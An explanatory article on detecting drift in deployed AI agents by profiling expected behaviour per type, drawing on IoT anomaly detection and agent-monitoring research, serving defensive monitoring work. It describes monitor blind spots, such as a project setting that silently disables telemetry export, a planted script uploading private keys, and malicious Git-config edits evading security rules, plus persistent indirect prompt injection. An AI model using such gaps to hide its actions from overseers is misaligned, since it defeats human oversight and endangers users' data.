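# Detecting drift in deployed AI instances by profiling expected behaviour per model type

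## Instances, types and what counts as drift

Profiling by type is a way to monitor many deployed systems at once. A monitor builds a profile of how systems of one type usually behave, then looks for any that stop behaving that way. The method comes from network security, where a home or office may have dozens of cheap connected devices with no defences of their own. A monitor with a profile of how one make of camera communicates can detect when a camera of that make does something else. The method also applies to AI models that companies run in many copies, but less easily, because each copy's behaviour depends on the software and instructions around it.

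A smart plug is an easy case because it does little besides switch a lamp on and off and exchange a few messages with its maker's server. If malware takes over a plug and starts contacting one address after another on the local network to find other devices to infect, a monitor can detect the change without recognising the malware, because plugs of this make never behave that way. Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues (2018), in *DÏoT*, built a monitor on this principle and tested it on household devices infected with the Mirai malware, including Edimax smart plugs. Detection is much easier for such devices because an appliance with a few functions has only a few patterns of traffic, and a description of one device type can cover nearly all of them.

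Suppose a company runs many coding agents, which are language models that read and edit a code base and run commands with little supervision. One of them stops running the test suite before it hands in its work. Coding agents often skip the tests, sometimes sensibly, as when they have only corrected a comment, so no single action is out of place. The evidence is that this agent runs the tests less often than it used to. Whether it runs them too rarely depends on the tasks it received and how its operators set it up, which is much of what makes drift hard to detect.

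### The terms

A model is a trained AI system, identified by its weights (the numbers that training produces) or by its version name. The scaffold, often called a "harness", is the software around the model that gives it tools, assembles its context and returns results to it. A configuration is the scaffold together with the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), tools, permissions and settings. An instance is one running deployment of a model in one configuration or, among devices, one physical plug. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes the model from the agent, which adds memory, tools and the loop that drives them, and both from the deployed system, which also includes other agents and human operators.

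A type is a class of instances that are expected to behave alike. For the plug, the type is the device model. For the coding agent, it could be every instance of an AI model or only the instances that run it in a given configuration. In an invented example that later sections reuse, a company runs 1,000 instances of one model. Half run under scaffold A, where 10% of runs end with a test, and half under scaffold B, where 50% do. The fleet average is 30%, which is not the usual rate under either scaffold. If one instance under B falls from 50% to 30%, it matches the fleet average, so a monitor that treats the model as the type would not flag it. If it falls to 10%, it matches the half of the fleet under scaffold A.

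A profile is the set of measurements that summarises an instance's behaviour over a period. For an agent, these measurements come from trajectories. A trajectory is the ordered record of the messages, tool calls, results and changes in one task. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, defines a profile as a function that takes an agent and a time window and returns a list of attributes with their values. Its example profile covers 30 days and lists a latency of 220 milliseconds, a refusal rate of 0.03 and an average trade of $5,000. If the agent's documentation specifies a response in under 200 milliseconds, the mismatch is worth flagging, but the cause could be a changed model, a shortage of computing resources or tampering.

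Drift detection should record several measurements because one score can miss important changes. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) argues that a single accuracy figure hides differences such as how readily a system gives way to a user who is confident and wrong. Similarly, the coding agent may keep solving tasks at its old rate for some time after it stops checking its work.

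The baseline is the statistical description of the profiles expected from a type, including their normal spread. The spread is essential because the same input can produce quite different outputs from one run to the next (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). Their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, draws on workshops with practitioners in 2025 and lists setting baselines and thresholds among the field's open gaps.

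Drift is a lasting departure of an instance's behaviour from its baseline, whatever the cause. A single afternoon of unusual behaviour is not drift. Some authors use the term more narrowly. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022), for example, reserves it for unforeseeable change, which excludes hotter weather every summer. Foreseeable variation therefore belongs in the baseline. If a coding agent does mostly maintenance at the end of each quarter, its baseline should allow for this.

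### Three standards of comparison

A monitor can compare an instance with its own past behaviour, with its peers or with a reference recorded in advance. Comparison with its past can show that the instance has changed, and roughly when, but not that it behaved well to begin with. Comparison with peers, meaning instances similar enough to serve as standards for one another, can show that one instance now differs from the rest, but it misses a change that affects all of them together. Comparison with a recorded reference can show that the instance has departed from what somebody examined or approved, but not whether the reference was right or still fits the work.

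Device makers can write the reference down before the first device ships. Lear notes in the Manufacturer Usage Description specification (RFC 8520) that a device with one purpose needs few kinds of communication, so its maker can declare them and a network can treat the rest as unintended. Lear excludes general-purpose computers, whose makers cannot foresee any particular pattern of communication. A coding agent with a command line is more like such a computer than like a single-purpose device such as a light bulb, so its reference will more often be a record of observed behaviour than a declaration.

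*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends monitoring an agent against the baseline fixed at its conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a system meets the law's requirements. Richard and colleagues describe a frozen twin, a copy of the system as certified, which periodically replays a sample of the live inputs. The comparison is unusually clean because both copies process the same inputs.

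A reference can also become wrong without anyone noticing. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a system with six specified personas that moved to a new development environment. Three of them disappeared and were replaced by three unspecified ones, apparently created by an AI assistant in that environment. Agents that faithfully follow a substituted specification will pass any check against it, so somebody also has to compare the deployed specification with the intended one. According to the paper, the substitution should also shift the measured profile, which seems plausible wherever records from before the move survive.

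### Changed work and changed responses

An instance receives work x and gives response y. P(x) is the mix of work, and P(y|x) is the distribution of responses to work of a given kind. A simple monitor observes only their combination, P(y) = Σ P(y|x) P(x), summed over the kinds of work.

*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a survey, counts any change in the joint distribution P(x, y) as drift. Since that distribution is the product of P(x) and P(y|x), at least one of the two must have changed. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) uses "virtual drift" for a change in P(x) alone and "real concept drift" for a change in P(y|x) alone. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) calls the first "covariate shift". In the literature on machine learning from changing data, y is typically the correct label,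 which a model must predict, so real drift means that the correct labels for given inputs have changed while the model has stayed the same. When y is what an agent does, a change in P(y|x) means that the agent's own behaviour has changed.

Suppose an instance under scaffold B runs a test at the end of 60% of its code changes and 10% of its documentation edits, and code makes up 80% of its work. Its overall rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. The project then enters a documentation phase and code falls to 20% of the work, so the rate drops to 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20, even though the agent responds to each kind of task exactly as before. A second instance keeps the original mix of work but now tests only 22.5% of its code changes, and its rate is also 0.8 × 0.225 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.20. The overall rate cannot distinguish the two cases. *Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual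 flow metering applications* (2022), a paper on software that estimates flow rates from other sensor readings, likewise concludes that an analyst who looks only at y cannot distinguish virtual from real drift. A monitor must therefore record the kind of task as well as whether the instance ran a test.

Agents partly determine their own input, x. Richard and colleagues observe that an agent selects sources and tools as it runs, so part of its input appears only during the task. If a changed agent opens different files, its input changes along with its behaviour, and a monitor that counts those files as "work received" will wrongly attribute the change to the workload. It is safer to define x as the task as it arrives, before the agent has acted.

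### Where drift comes from

A change in the weights is one obvious possible cause of drift. A provider may put new weights behind an old name, or requests may reach the wrong servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected about 0.8% of requests on August 5, and 16% in the worst hour of August 31, after a routine change in load balancing. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to return to it. From outside, some instances would have seemed to drift while others, nominally identical, did not. The serving system can also alter a model's output without any change to the weights. For example, a separate misconfiguration sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

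Edits to the prompt and settings are a second source. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes in the products around its models. The models' API was unaffected. One change lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from high to medium. Another added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression from that instruction, but during the investigation, one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop for two models.

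The remaining change in that episode was a bug that wiped the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had sat idle for an hour. Users met an agent that repeated itself and chose odd tools. Accumulated memory can affect behaviour as much as lost memory. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical surveillance system that carries its own inferences, mixed with its observations, from one watch to the next. Its behaviour comes to depend on material that did not exist when testers examined it, although no version number has changed. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (2026) likewise distinguishes between drift that emerges from an agent's continuing interaction and drift that starts with a shift in training data.

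Tools also change, often because third parties modify them. *MCPShield* (2026) is a defence for agents that use external tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Part of it checks for tool servers that gradually change their descriptions or behaviour, or that become malicious only after repeated calls.

The last cause is hostile input. A web page or document that an agent retrieves may contain instructions that the model may mistake for commands, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. A single hijacked run is an incident and would not meet the definition of drift. If the planted text is saved in the agent's memory, or in a file it reads every morning, the effect persists and counts as drift.

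Any of these causes could lower the testing rate, so the profile alone will rarely identify which one did. This is a good reason for operators to keep the versioned snapshots of tools, memory and policies that *AI Agents Under EU Law* calls for.

### Drift, harm and errors of detection

Drift is not always harmful. An agent that receives a better tool will depart from its baseline, and its owner will welcome the change. *MCPShield* therefore does not treat a change as malicious in itself. Richard and colleagues note that, in the military setting, a system that reorders its priorities because of fresh intelligence can look identical from outside to one that does so because it has misread the commander's intent.

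Harmless drift may still give warning of harm. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) simulates decisions that fall into eight categories, one of them prohibited, over episodes of 300 steps. Probability first shifts among the permitted categories, and only later does the prohibited category pass the threshold for a violation. A monitor that compares the whole distribution with the expected one detects the first shift, before there are any prohibited actions to count. This order of events is built into the simulation, so the result supports early warning where harm does begin with a harmless shift, but doesn't show how often that happens.

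Behaviour can also be harmful without drifting. Scaffold A's instances finish 90% of their runs without a test. If that practice lets faults through, it will do so every day, and comparing an instance with its past or with other instances under A will not reveal the problem. Nguyen and colleagues face the same limit. They state the assumption that manufacturers do not ship compromised devices, which gives each device type a clean period to learn from. If a device does ship compromised, its malicious traffic becomes part of the baseline.

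Two rates measure how well a monitor separates drift from normal variation. The false positive rate is the share of tests on normal instances that raise an alarm, and the detection rate is the share of tests on drifted instances that raise one. Neither means much alone, since a monitor that always raises an alarm detects all drift. The simulation above therefore held both monitors to a false positive rate of at most 5% before comparing them. Nguyen and colleagues report a detection rate of 95.6%, with no false alarms in a trial in a real smart home. AI services vary more in normal use than smart plugs do, and Anthropic found the first complaints in both of its incidents hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in user feedback.

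The invented fleet shows the trade-off between the two rates. Suppose a monitor examines 20 independent runs of an instance under scaffold B and raises an alarm if five or fewer end with a test. A normal instance, which ends 50% of its runs with a test, sets off the alarm about 2% of the time. An instance that has fallen to 10% sets it off 99% of the time, but one that has fallen to 30% does so only 42% of the time. Raising the limit from five runs to six increases the detection rate for the 30% instance to 61%, but nearly triples the false positive rate, to 5.8%.

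## How device networks build one baseline per device type

The trade-off between missed drift and false alarms is mildest where normal behaviour varies little within a type, as it does among household devices. DÏoT, the system that Nguyen and colleagues tested on infected smart plugs, takes advantage of this by keeping a separate baseline for each device type. A security gateway connects the devices of one home or small office to the internet and monitors their traffic. The gateway does the monitoring because few of the devices have enough memory, computing power or energy to do it themselves. A central service, which a large technology company might run, stores a model of normal traffic for each device type and sends these models to the gateways.

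### Identifying the type

When a device joins the network, the gateway must identify its type before choosing a baseline. DÏoT uses an existing method, AuDI, which fingerprints each device's communication and clusters similar fingerprints. Each cluster becomes a type with an arbitrary number, so nobody has to label the traffic by hand. AuDI takes 30 minutes to identify a device's type and is right 98.2% of the time.

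These types group devices that communicate alike, which depends more on shared hardware and software than on doing the same job. Nguyen and colleagues sorted 33 devices into 23 types. One type contains a kettle and a coffee machine from the same manufacturer. Another contains five D-Link products: a smart plug, a siren and sensors for doors, motion and water. D-Link's three cameras, however, fall into two types.

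### From packets to an alarm

DÏoT turns each packet of network traffic into a symbol based on seven characteristics: its direction, the type of port at each end, its length, its TCP flags, its protocols and the time since the previous packet. Ports are numbered endpoints that keep one service's traffic apart from another's, and TCP flags mark steps such as opening and closing a connection. None of the seven characteristics requires reading the packet's contents. Attacks tend to disturb several of them at once. For instance, a device that floods a target sends packets in quick succession and gets no replies.

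DÏoT groups lengths and times into a few bins. The eight most common lengths each have their own bin, and all other lengths share a ninth. Each combination of the seven values gets its own symbol, so each device type has its own vocabulary of symbols.

Counting the symbols would not be enough, because an Edimax plug infected with Mirai sends many of the same symbols as a healthy one. DÏoT therefore models their order. It uses a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before. For each packet, the network estimates how probable its symbol is, given the 20 symbols before it:

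pᵢ = P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₂₀, …, sᵢ₋₁)

Here sᵢ is the symbol of packet i. The packet counts as anomalous if pᵢ is below 0.01. In one recording of an infected Edimax plug, the malware's packets had probabilities below 0.0001. A harmless packet right after two of them had an even lower probability, below 0.000001, because that sequence had not occurred in training.

The gateway examines windows of 250 consecutive packets and raises an alarm only if more than half the packets in a window are anomalous, because harmless traffic also contains occasional unfamiliar packets.

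### Training a shared model without pooling traffic

A smart plug in one home produces little traffic, so its gateway would need a long time to learn what is normal. Many homes have the same plug, but their owners may not want to send records of their traffic to a central service. DÏoT therefore uses federated learning, in which each gateway trains a model on its local traffic and shares only the model updates.

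The service first sends the current model for a type to every gateway that has such a device. At the very start, this model's weights are random. Each gateway trains the model further on its own device's traffic and returns the updated weights. The service then combines them into a new shared model, G, by a weighted average:

G = Σ (nᵢ / n) Wᵢ

Wᵢ stands for the weights from gateway i, nᵢ for the number of samples it trained on and n for the total across all gateways. Suppose three gateways train on 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 samples, and one weight comes out as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. Its shared value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. A plain average would be about 0.37, but the weighting moves the value towards the result from the gateway with the most data. The service sends the new model back to the gateways, which use it for detection and later train it again.

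Nguyen and colleagues simulated this process by giving each gateway a small random share of their data. As they increased the number of gateways from 2 to 15, the false positive rate fell by about 21 percentage points, to zero, while the detection rate fell by about 3 points. With 15 gateways, federated training had a detection rate of 94.07%, compared with 95.60% for training on the same data in one place, and neither produced false alarms. Because the shares were random draws from one dataset, the simulated gateways differed less than real homes would, so federated training may lose more accuracy in practice.

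For the two Edimax plugs, less than 25 hours of traffic was enough to bring false alarms to zero. Ten gateways could supply that by contributing about 2.5 hours each.

### What the DÏoT tests measured

The researchers recorded three kinds of traffic. In the laboratory, they performed each user action 20 times on each device and also recorded longer periods of occasional use. They then placed 14 devices in several homes and recorded a week of everyday use. For attack traffic, they infected the five devices that proved vulnerable to Mirai (two cameras, two smart plugs and a router) and recorded each stage of the malware's activity.

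Detection varied by stage of the Mirai attack. DÏoT flagged every window while Mirai was preparing a device for infection and while an infected device was scanning for others, 93.45% of windows during infection, and 88.96% during flooding attacks. In standby, when an infected device only waits for commands, it flagged 33.33%. The reported overall rate of 95.6% equals the unweighted average of the four active stages, so it evidently excludes standby.

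Mirai is hard to detect in standby because it sends so little traffic. At 0.05 packets per second, a window of 250 packets takes over 80 minutes to fill, and successful detections took 68 minutes on average. A gateway present from the start would probably have detected Mirai much earlier, since DÏoT needed only 223 of the more than 900 packets that Mirai sends before infection. A device that is already infected when it joins the network and then stays quiet is a more serious gap.

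The headline numbers are less reliable for two reasons. The researchers chose the thresholds of 0.01 and 0.5 partly by how well they performed on the Mirai recordings, then measured the detection rate on the same recordings. They expect DÏoT to detect other botnets too, but did not test any. DÏoT also raised no false alarms, but that test lasted only one week, and a system that averaged three false alarms a week would still have about a 5% chance of a week with none.

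### One model per type or one model for everything

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a single model on the traffic of all 14 household devices. It detected slightly more attacks than the separate models (97.21% against 95.6%), but its false positive rate was 0.67%, compared with zero for the separate models. The devices produced about 1,300 windows a day, so this rate means around eight false alarms daily, and more in a home with more devices. Few households would keep such a system switched on. The comparison is incomplete because the two approaches had different false positive rates. A stricter threshold might have removed most of the single model's false alarms, but the researchers do not report how many attacks it would then have missed.

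A pooled baseline would probably do worse, because it can hide behaviour that is abnormal for one device type but normal for another. *Detecting Behavioral Change of IoT Devices using Clustering-Based Network Traffic Modeling*, by Sivanathan, Habibi Gharakheili and Sivaraman, measured how much traffic devices receive when they set their clocks over the network. A LiFX light bulb received 8 to 12 bytes per minute, while a Netatmo camera received 0 to 700. A bulb that received 300 bytes per minute would be far outside its own range but well within the camera's. The invented fleet of coding agents has the same problem, since a testing rate that is abnormal under one scaffold can be ordinary under another.

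A single model can avoid this mistake if it can work out from other measurements that the traffic comes from a bulb, and then apply the bulb's narrow range. It can also take the device type as an input. Wang and Pan, in *MBM-IoT*, trained one network on several device types, gave it the type with each traffic sample, and set separate alarm thresholds for each type. They report that it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of normal samples and missed fewer than 1% of attacks. This suggests that the baseline should depend on the device type, and that separate models are only one way to achieve that.

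Wang and Pan's data came from *N-BaIoT* (Meidan, Bohadana and colleagues, 2018), which had used a separate model for each of nine devices. Each model was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained only on normal traffic reconstructs normal traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack. The inputs were 115 statistics of recent traffic, measured over periods from a tenth of a second to a minute. Judging each sample alone produced false alarms on 5 to 7% of normal traffic. Taking a majority vote over a run of samples reduced the mean false alarm rate to 0.7%, and the system detected every attack by two botnets, Mirai and BASHLITE.

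The two papers report different results for this method. Wang and Pan tested one autoencoder per device on the same data and found that it missed some BASHLITE floods. They do not explain the discrepancy, so it is hard to know how much of their own model's advantage is real.

*Device-Specific Anomaly Detection Models for IoT Systems*, by Golestani and Makaroff, is a broader test. It compares a single model for all devices with separate models for each device or each category, such as cameras or doorbells, using eight learning methods and two datasets. Four were one-class methods, which train only on normal traffic, as DÏoT does. The other four also trained on labelled attacks. With these four, a single model did about as well as separate ones on the N-BaIoT data and better on the second dataset, which covered 62 devices.

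Among the one-class methods, whether separate models helped depended on both the method and the data. On N-BaIoT, the accuracy of isolation forest, which looks for records that are easy to isolate from the rest, rose from 20.8% with a single model to 40.7% with one per device. With the same change, the accuracy of local outlier factor, which looks for records in sparsely populated regions of the data, fell from 99.2% to 70.8% on N-BaIoT but rose from 69.0% to 77.4% on the second dataset. Overall, separate models were more accurate in five of the eight comparisons. Accuracy is also a poor guide on N-BaIoT, because attacks make up 92% of the records and a detector that flagged everything would score about 92%.

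Golestani and Makaroff conclude that separate models work best for devices with plenty of data and one dominant kind of traffic. Cameras in the second dataset fit this conclusion, since they supplied 34% of the records and 84% of those were normal. Their other main example, a group of devices whose records were 99% attacks, supports it less well because a one-class method isn't trained on attacks.

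No single level of grouping worked best for all devices. The two doorbells in N-BaIoT did better with a shared model under one-class methods, while its four security cameras did better with a model each. In the second dataset, cameras did better with a shared model and hubs with their own. A category as broad as "cameras" can include devices that communicate differently, whereas DÏoT defines its types by how devices communicate. The best detection method can also differ between devices. Legkodymov and Levshun compared three one-class methods on 11 devices in *Exploring Efficiency of Machine Learning in Profiling of Internet of Things Devices*, and each method was the best for at least one device.

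*Per-Device Behavioral Anomaly Detection in IoMT Networks* (Limeira, Roque and colleagues, 2026) separated the choice of training data from the choice of how to score deviations, which such comparisons often mix together. The study trained one autoencoder for each of four cameras from a dataset of medical and monitoring devices, and compared these with a model trained on a mixed pool of devices. It scored each model in two ways. The first used the overall reconstruction error, with a threshold intended to flag 1% of normal traffic. The second set a separate threshold for each of 28 traffic measurements and raised an alarm if any measurement exceeded its threshold. The table gives the average results for behavioural attacks, such as scanning a network or impersonating another machine on it, and for traffic floods.

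| Training data | Scoring | Behavioural attacks detected | Network floods detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One camera | Overall error | 83.6% | 94.2% | 1.2% |
| One camera | Any measurement | 94.5% | 100% | 6.3% |
| Mixed pool | Overall error | 52.4% | 74.9% | 0.9% |
| Mixed pool | Any measurement | 68.1% | 100% | 9.0% |

Separate training raised the detection of behavioural attacks by 26 to 31 percentage points. The more sensitive scoring raised it by 11 to 16 points but also caused many more false alarms. A single-camera model with overall scoring detected more behavioural attacks than the mixed model with sensitive scoring, 83.6% against 68.1%, and had a much lower false positive rate. A difference in thresholds cannot explain that result, which helps with the question that the DÏoT comparison left open. For floods, separate training made no difference under the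 sensitive scoring, presumably because a flood stands out against almost any baseline.

The mixed pool, however, held about 110,000 training samples, compared with 5,500 to 16,400 for each camera, and included devices other than the four cameras. Limeira and colleagues did not train a model on the four cameras together, and they acknowledge that their results therefore do not isolate the effect of specialisation. The experiment is good evidence against a very broad baseline, but it cannot show whether a monitor needs a separate baseline for each camera or could use one for similar cameras.

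### Baselines that the manufacturer declares

All of these systems learn their baselines from traffic. Under the Manufacturer Usage Description standard, or MUD (RFC 8520), a manufacturer instead declares rules for a device's traffic. These rules require no learning period, so a device that is already infected when it arrives cannot corrupt the baseline. They also cover functions that the owner rarely uses, if the manufacturer declared them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a gateway could also use the declaration to identify a device's type.

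Sivanathan and colleagues observe that writing the rules for every device can be tedious and may require experts. They also note that such rules reduce the opportunities for attack but do not prevent sophisticated attacks. If the rules only list permitted connections, for example, a hijacked camera can misuse one of them. An earlier system they describe therefore combined the two kinds of baseline. It took the permitted traffic from the declaration, then learned how active each permitted connection normally was, so that it could detect floods that broke no rule.

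### What the method assumes and what a firmware update changes

A learned baseline works best for devices with few functions. In the N-BaIoT tests, a Philips baby monitor had the highest false positive rate, even though it supplied the most training data. It had the widest range of functions, including an intercom, motion and sound detection, and sensors for light, temperature and humidity. Meidan and colleagues found that false alarms were more common on devices whose incoming traffic varied more. They suggest that large organisations could score devices for predictability and refuse to connect those that score too low. Nguyen and colleagues argue that malware also has more difficulty hiding on a device with few functions. On a smart plug, for example, it would have to scan or flood a network while sending the packets the plug normally sends, in their usual order. They did not test this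 argument against malware designed to imitate a device.

The monitor must also know the device's type. Limeira and colleagues, whose results are among the strongest, used the device labels supplied with their dataset, so their detection rates apply only when every sample reaches the right model. In a real network, the monitor has to infer the type from traffic, and different types can produce similar traffic. Sivanathan and colleagues found that their model of an Amazon Echo speaker accepted 99.8% of the traffic samples from an HP printer as normal. They resolved such conflicts by choosing the model with the highest confidence and waiting until the same model was chosen consistently, which took more than a day in one example.

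The training traffic must also be clean. Meidan and colleagues collected theirs immediately after installing each device, before an attacker was likely to have reached it.

Finally, the method assumes that a device's software stays the same, but manufacturers regularly change it through firmware updates. Sivanathan and colleagues recorded what appears to be the effect of such an update on a Dropcam security camera. Their system checks each device's traffic every minute and keeps a score between 0.01 and 0.99, which rises when the traffic fits the baseline and falls when it does not. The camera's score stayed high throughout November 2016. The camera went offline on December 5, and after it returned on December 25, its score dropped to 0.01 and stayed there for most of January.

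The change was small. The camera's main connection to its maker's server carried packets of the same size as before, but less often. Outgoing traffic fell from 1,896 to 1,120 bits per second and incoming traffic from 584 to 424. After confirming the update, the researchers added two weeks of new traffic to the training data, and the score recovered. Until then, the monitor could hardly have detected an attack on this camera, because the score was already at its minimum.

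An update can undermine the other assumptions too. It may add functions, which makes normal behaviour harder to describe. While it is spreading, devices of the same model run different software and may no longer behave as one type. The monitor also needs a new learning period, but the device is no longer fresh from the factory and may have been exposed to attackers for months. Adding new traffic to the old, as Sivanathan and colleagues did, makes the baseline cover both versions' behaviour, so the monitor is less likely to detect a device that returns to the old version.

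A sudden change can also occur without an update or an attack. In the same study, a Triby speaker's score fell several times because one of its manufacturer's servers had stopped working.

DÏoT proposes solving this by comparing gateways. If many of them report alarms for the same device type within a short time, the central service can treat the change as an update, cancel the alarms and retrain both the baseline and the method that identifies the type. A fast-spreading infection would produce the same pattern, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a human expert confirm each cancellation, which they consider a small burden because updates are rare. They did not test this procedure, which also depends on updates reaching many homes at nearly the same time. If a manufacturer releases an update gradually, the first homes to receive it may be too few for the service to recognise the pattern,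 and their gateways will report healthy devices as compromised.

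## Turning an agent's activity into a measurable profile

DÏoT could learn what was normal for a smart plug because it first reduced each packet to a symbol from a small vocabulary. An AI agent's activity has no standard unit like this. The agent writes text, calls tools, starts programs, contacts servers and spends money, and a monitor can record any of these. What it records determines which changes it can detect, what access it needs and how much it exposes about the agent's users.

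### Layers of observation

The richest layer is text: the prompts, the model's replies and, where the provider returns it, its reasoning. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), which identifies the models behind automated attacks, sets traps in which an agent must justify a tool call in writing. It finds that free prose is a strong enough signal to tell model versions apart. But instructions also affect style. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) told five open-weight models to claim to be GPT-4o. A classifier based on writing style then picked the right model out of six in only 29.6% of trials. A monitor that relies on style could therefore mistake a new line in the system prompt for a new model.

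Text is also the most private layer. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's traces leave out prompt text, tool inputs and tool content unless someone switches each of them on. In OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting such records, the *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also make the system prompt an opt-in field, and the *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* do the same for the model's replies.

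Tool calls give a monitor the names and order of an agent's actions without their content. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can export a record of each prompt, model request and tool result, along with running totals of tokens, cost and lines of code. The company that runs the agents can easily access these records, but they have gaps. A project's settings file can turn off an export unless an administrator has locked that setting, so an instance that seems to have stopped calling tools may still be calling them without exporting the records.

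The record of a tool call can also omit much of what the call did. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a script called sync_cache.sh from a package of instructions it has been given. The trajectory contains only one command, which finished successfully, but the script has uploaded the user's private keys to an outside server.

That upload is visible at a lower level, in the system calls that programs use to request that the operating system start other programs, open files or connect to the network. Recording these calls requires control of the machine. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, use eBPF, a mechanism for running small, checked programs inside the Linux kernel. They point out that system calls show what an agent does but not why, so an agent writing a data-analysis script looks the same as a hijacked agent writing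 a malicious one. AgentSight therefore also captures the agent's exchanges with its model, after decryption, and matches them to the system calls that follow. It slowed Claude Code by an average of 2.9% on three tasks. The drawback is that the monitor reads all the text again.

Cost and timing require the least access, since bills and timestamps are often enough, and they can be distinctive. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models browse Wikipedia and Amazon while a script in each page logged their clicks, scrolls and keystrokes. When all the models used the same scaffold, a classifier identified the best-recognised one with an F1 score of 96%. F1 combines how many of a model's sessions the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model. The pauses between actions were the strongest clues.

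Those clues are fragile. When the researchers inserted random delays, the classifier's performance fell sharply. It largely recovered only after retraining on delayed sessions, which made it rely more on what the agents did. A busy server or a move to different hardware might also change the pauses. If only an instance's timing has changed, its operators should check the servers before they suspect the agent.

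### How AgentSpy summarises a run

An agent makes an enormous number of system calls, and process IDs change from run to run, so a monitor cannot compare two raw logs line by line. AgentSpy runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine, records the system calls and network traffic of every program the agent starts, and keeps only the commands run, the files read or written and the hosts contacted. It represents these as a star-shaped graph, with the run at the centre and an edge to each resource labelled with the number of times the agent used it.

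To compare runs a and b, AgentSpy converts the counts for each resource type into proportions and calculates

sim(a, b) = Σ min(pₐ(r), p_b(r)) / Σ max(pₐ(r), p_b(r))

where pₐ(r) is resource r's share of all uses of that type in run a. Suppose one run contacts the citation database Crossref ten times and a second database, OpenAlex, twice, while another run contacts each six times. The shares are 5/6 and 1/6 in the first run, and 1/2 and 1/2 in the second. The similarity is (1/2 + 1/6) / (5/6 + 1/2) = 0.5. The overall score is the average for commands, files and hosts.

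Bühler and colleagues tested this on 77 tasks, running each task three times on each of three recent models. They compared sets of three runs of the same task with sets in which one or two runs came from another task. The runs in the same-task set were more similar to each other in 92.2% of comparisons. For one of the models, GPT-5.6 Terra, the average similarity was 0.60 within same-task sets and 0.30 within mixed ones.

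This test was fairly easy because the researchers paired each task with the one whose guidance documents differed most from its own. It also tested whether the graph reflects a change of task, not a change in the agent's habits. The average of 0.60 shows how much one model in one configuration varies when it repeats a single task.

The graph helps identify what changed. In one example, an agent checked a bibliography for fabricated entries three times and passed all nine tests each time. The commands from two of the runs had a similarity of 0.67, but those from the third scored only 0.36 against either. The counts showed that the agent had used the Bing and DuckDuckGo search engines in the third run.

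Some harmful acts look ordinary even in complete records. AgentSpy also applies fixed security rules to system calls. These rules caught 14 of the 18 planted attacks that an agent carried out and raised no alerts in the 32 runs without an attack. In the four attacks they missed, a script added a malicious address to the project's Git settings, which is an ordinary edit to a file the agent is allowed to change. The monitoring caused no significant slowdown, but ten runs per condition were enough to detect only a large one.

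### From raw events to shared actions

File names and hosts are mostly specific to one project, so actions are a better basis for comparing agents across projects. An agent may read a file with a dedicated tool in one scaffold and by printing it in a command line in another, so a monitor can map each event to a shared action such as read, edit or test. Some cases need a decision, such as whether a throwaway script that reproduces a bug counts as a test, and the monitor must apply the same rule to every instance.

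The simplest profile is the share of an agent's actions that belong to each type. Shares ignore order, which can matter. An agent that does "edit, test, edit, test" has the same shares as one that does "edit, edit, test, test", but only the first tests every change before making another. Transition probabilities capture the difference. The probability that a test follows an edit is the number of edit-to-test steps divided by the number of steps that start from an edit. It is 2/2 for the first agent and 1/2 for the second.

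Zhao and colleagues tested how much the order of an agent's actions helps identify its model. They asked agents to copy awkward strings into a tool's input, which often caused errors, and recorded how the agents repaired them. Counts of the repair operations identified the model in 77.0% of trials, while a method that used the first error and the order of the repairs identified it in 96.0%. Order especially helped distinguish the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, which made the same initial errors because they split text into the same units. The first error alone could not separate them, but adding the repairs raised accuracy to 93.0%. The study used older models under one scaffold, and each trial used 50 strings chosen to cause errors, so order may help less in ordinary work.

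### Learning a vocabulary of procedures

Single actions and pairs may be too short to describe an agent's habits. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) presents ProcGrep, a software library that learns longer procedures from agents' trajectories. It uses byte-pair encoding, a method language models use to build words from smaller pieces. Every action starts as its own entry in the vocabulary. The algorithm finds the most frequent adjacent pair, adds it as a new entry, replaces the pair wherever it occurs, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

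In the sequence read, edit, test, read, edit, test, edit, test, submit, the most frequent pair is edit–test, which occurs three times, so it becomes one entry. The most frequent pair is then read followed by edit–test, which occurs twice and also becomes one entry. The nine actions are now four entries: read–edit–test, read–edit–test, edit–test and submit.

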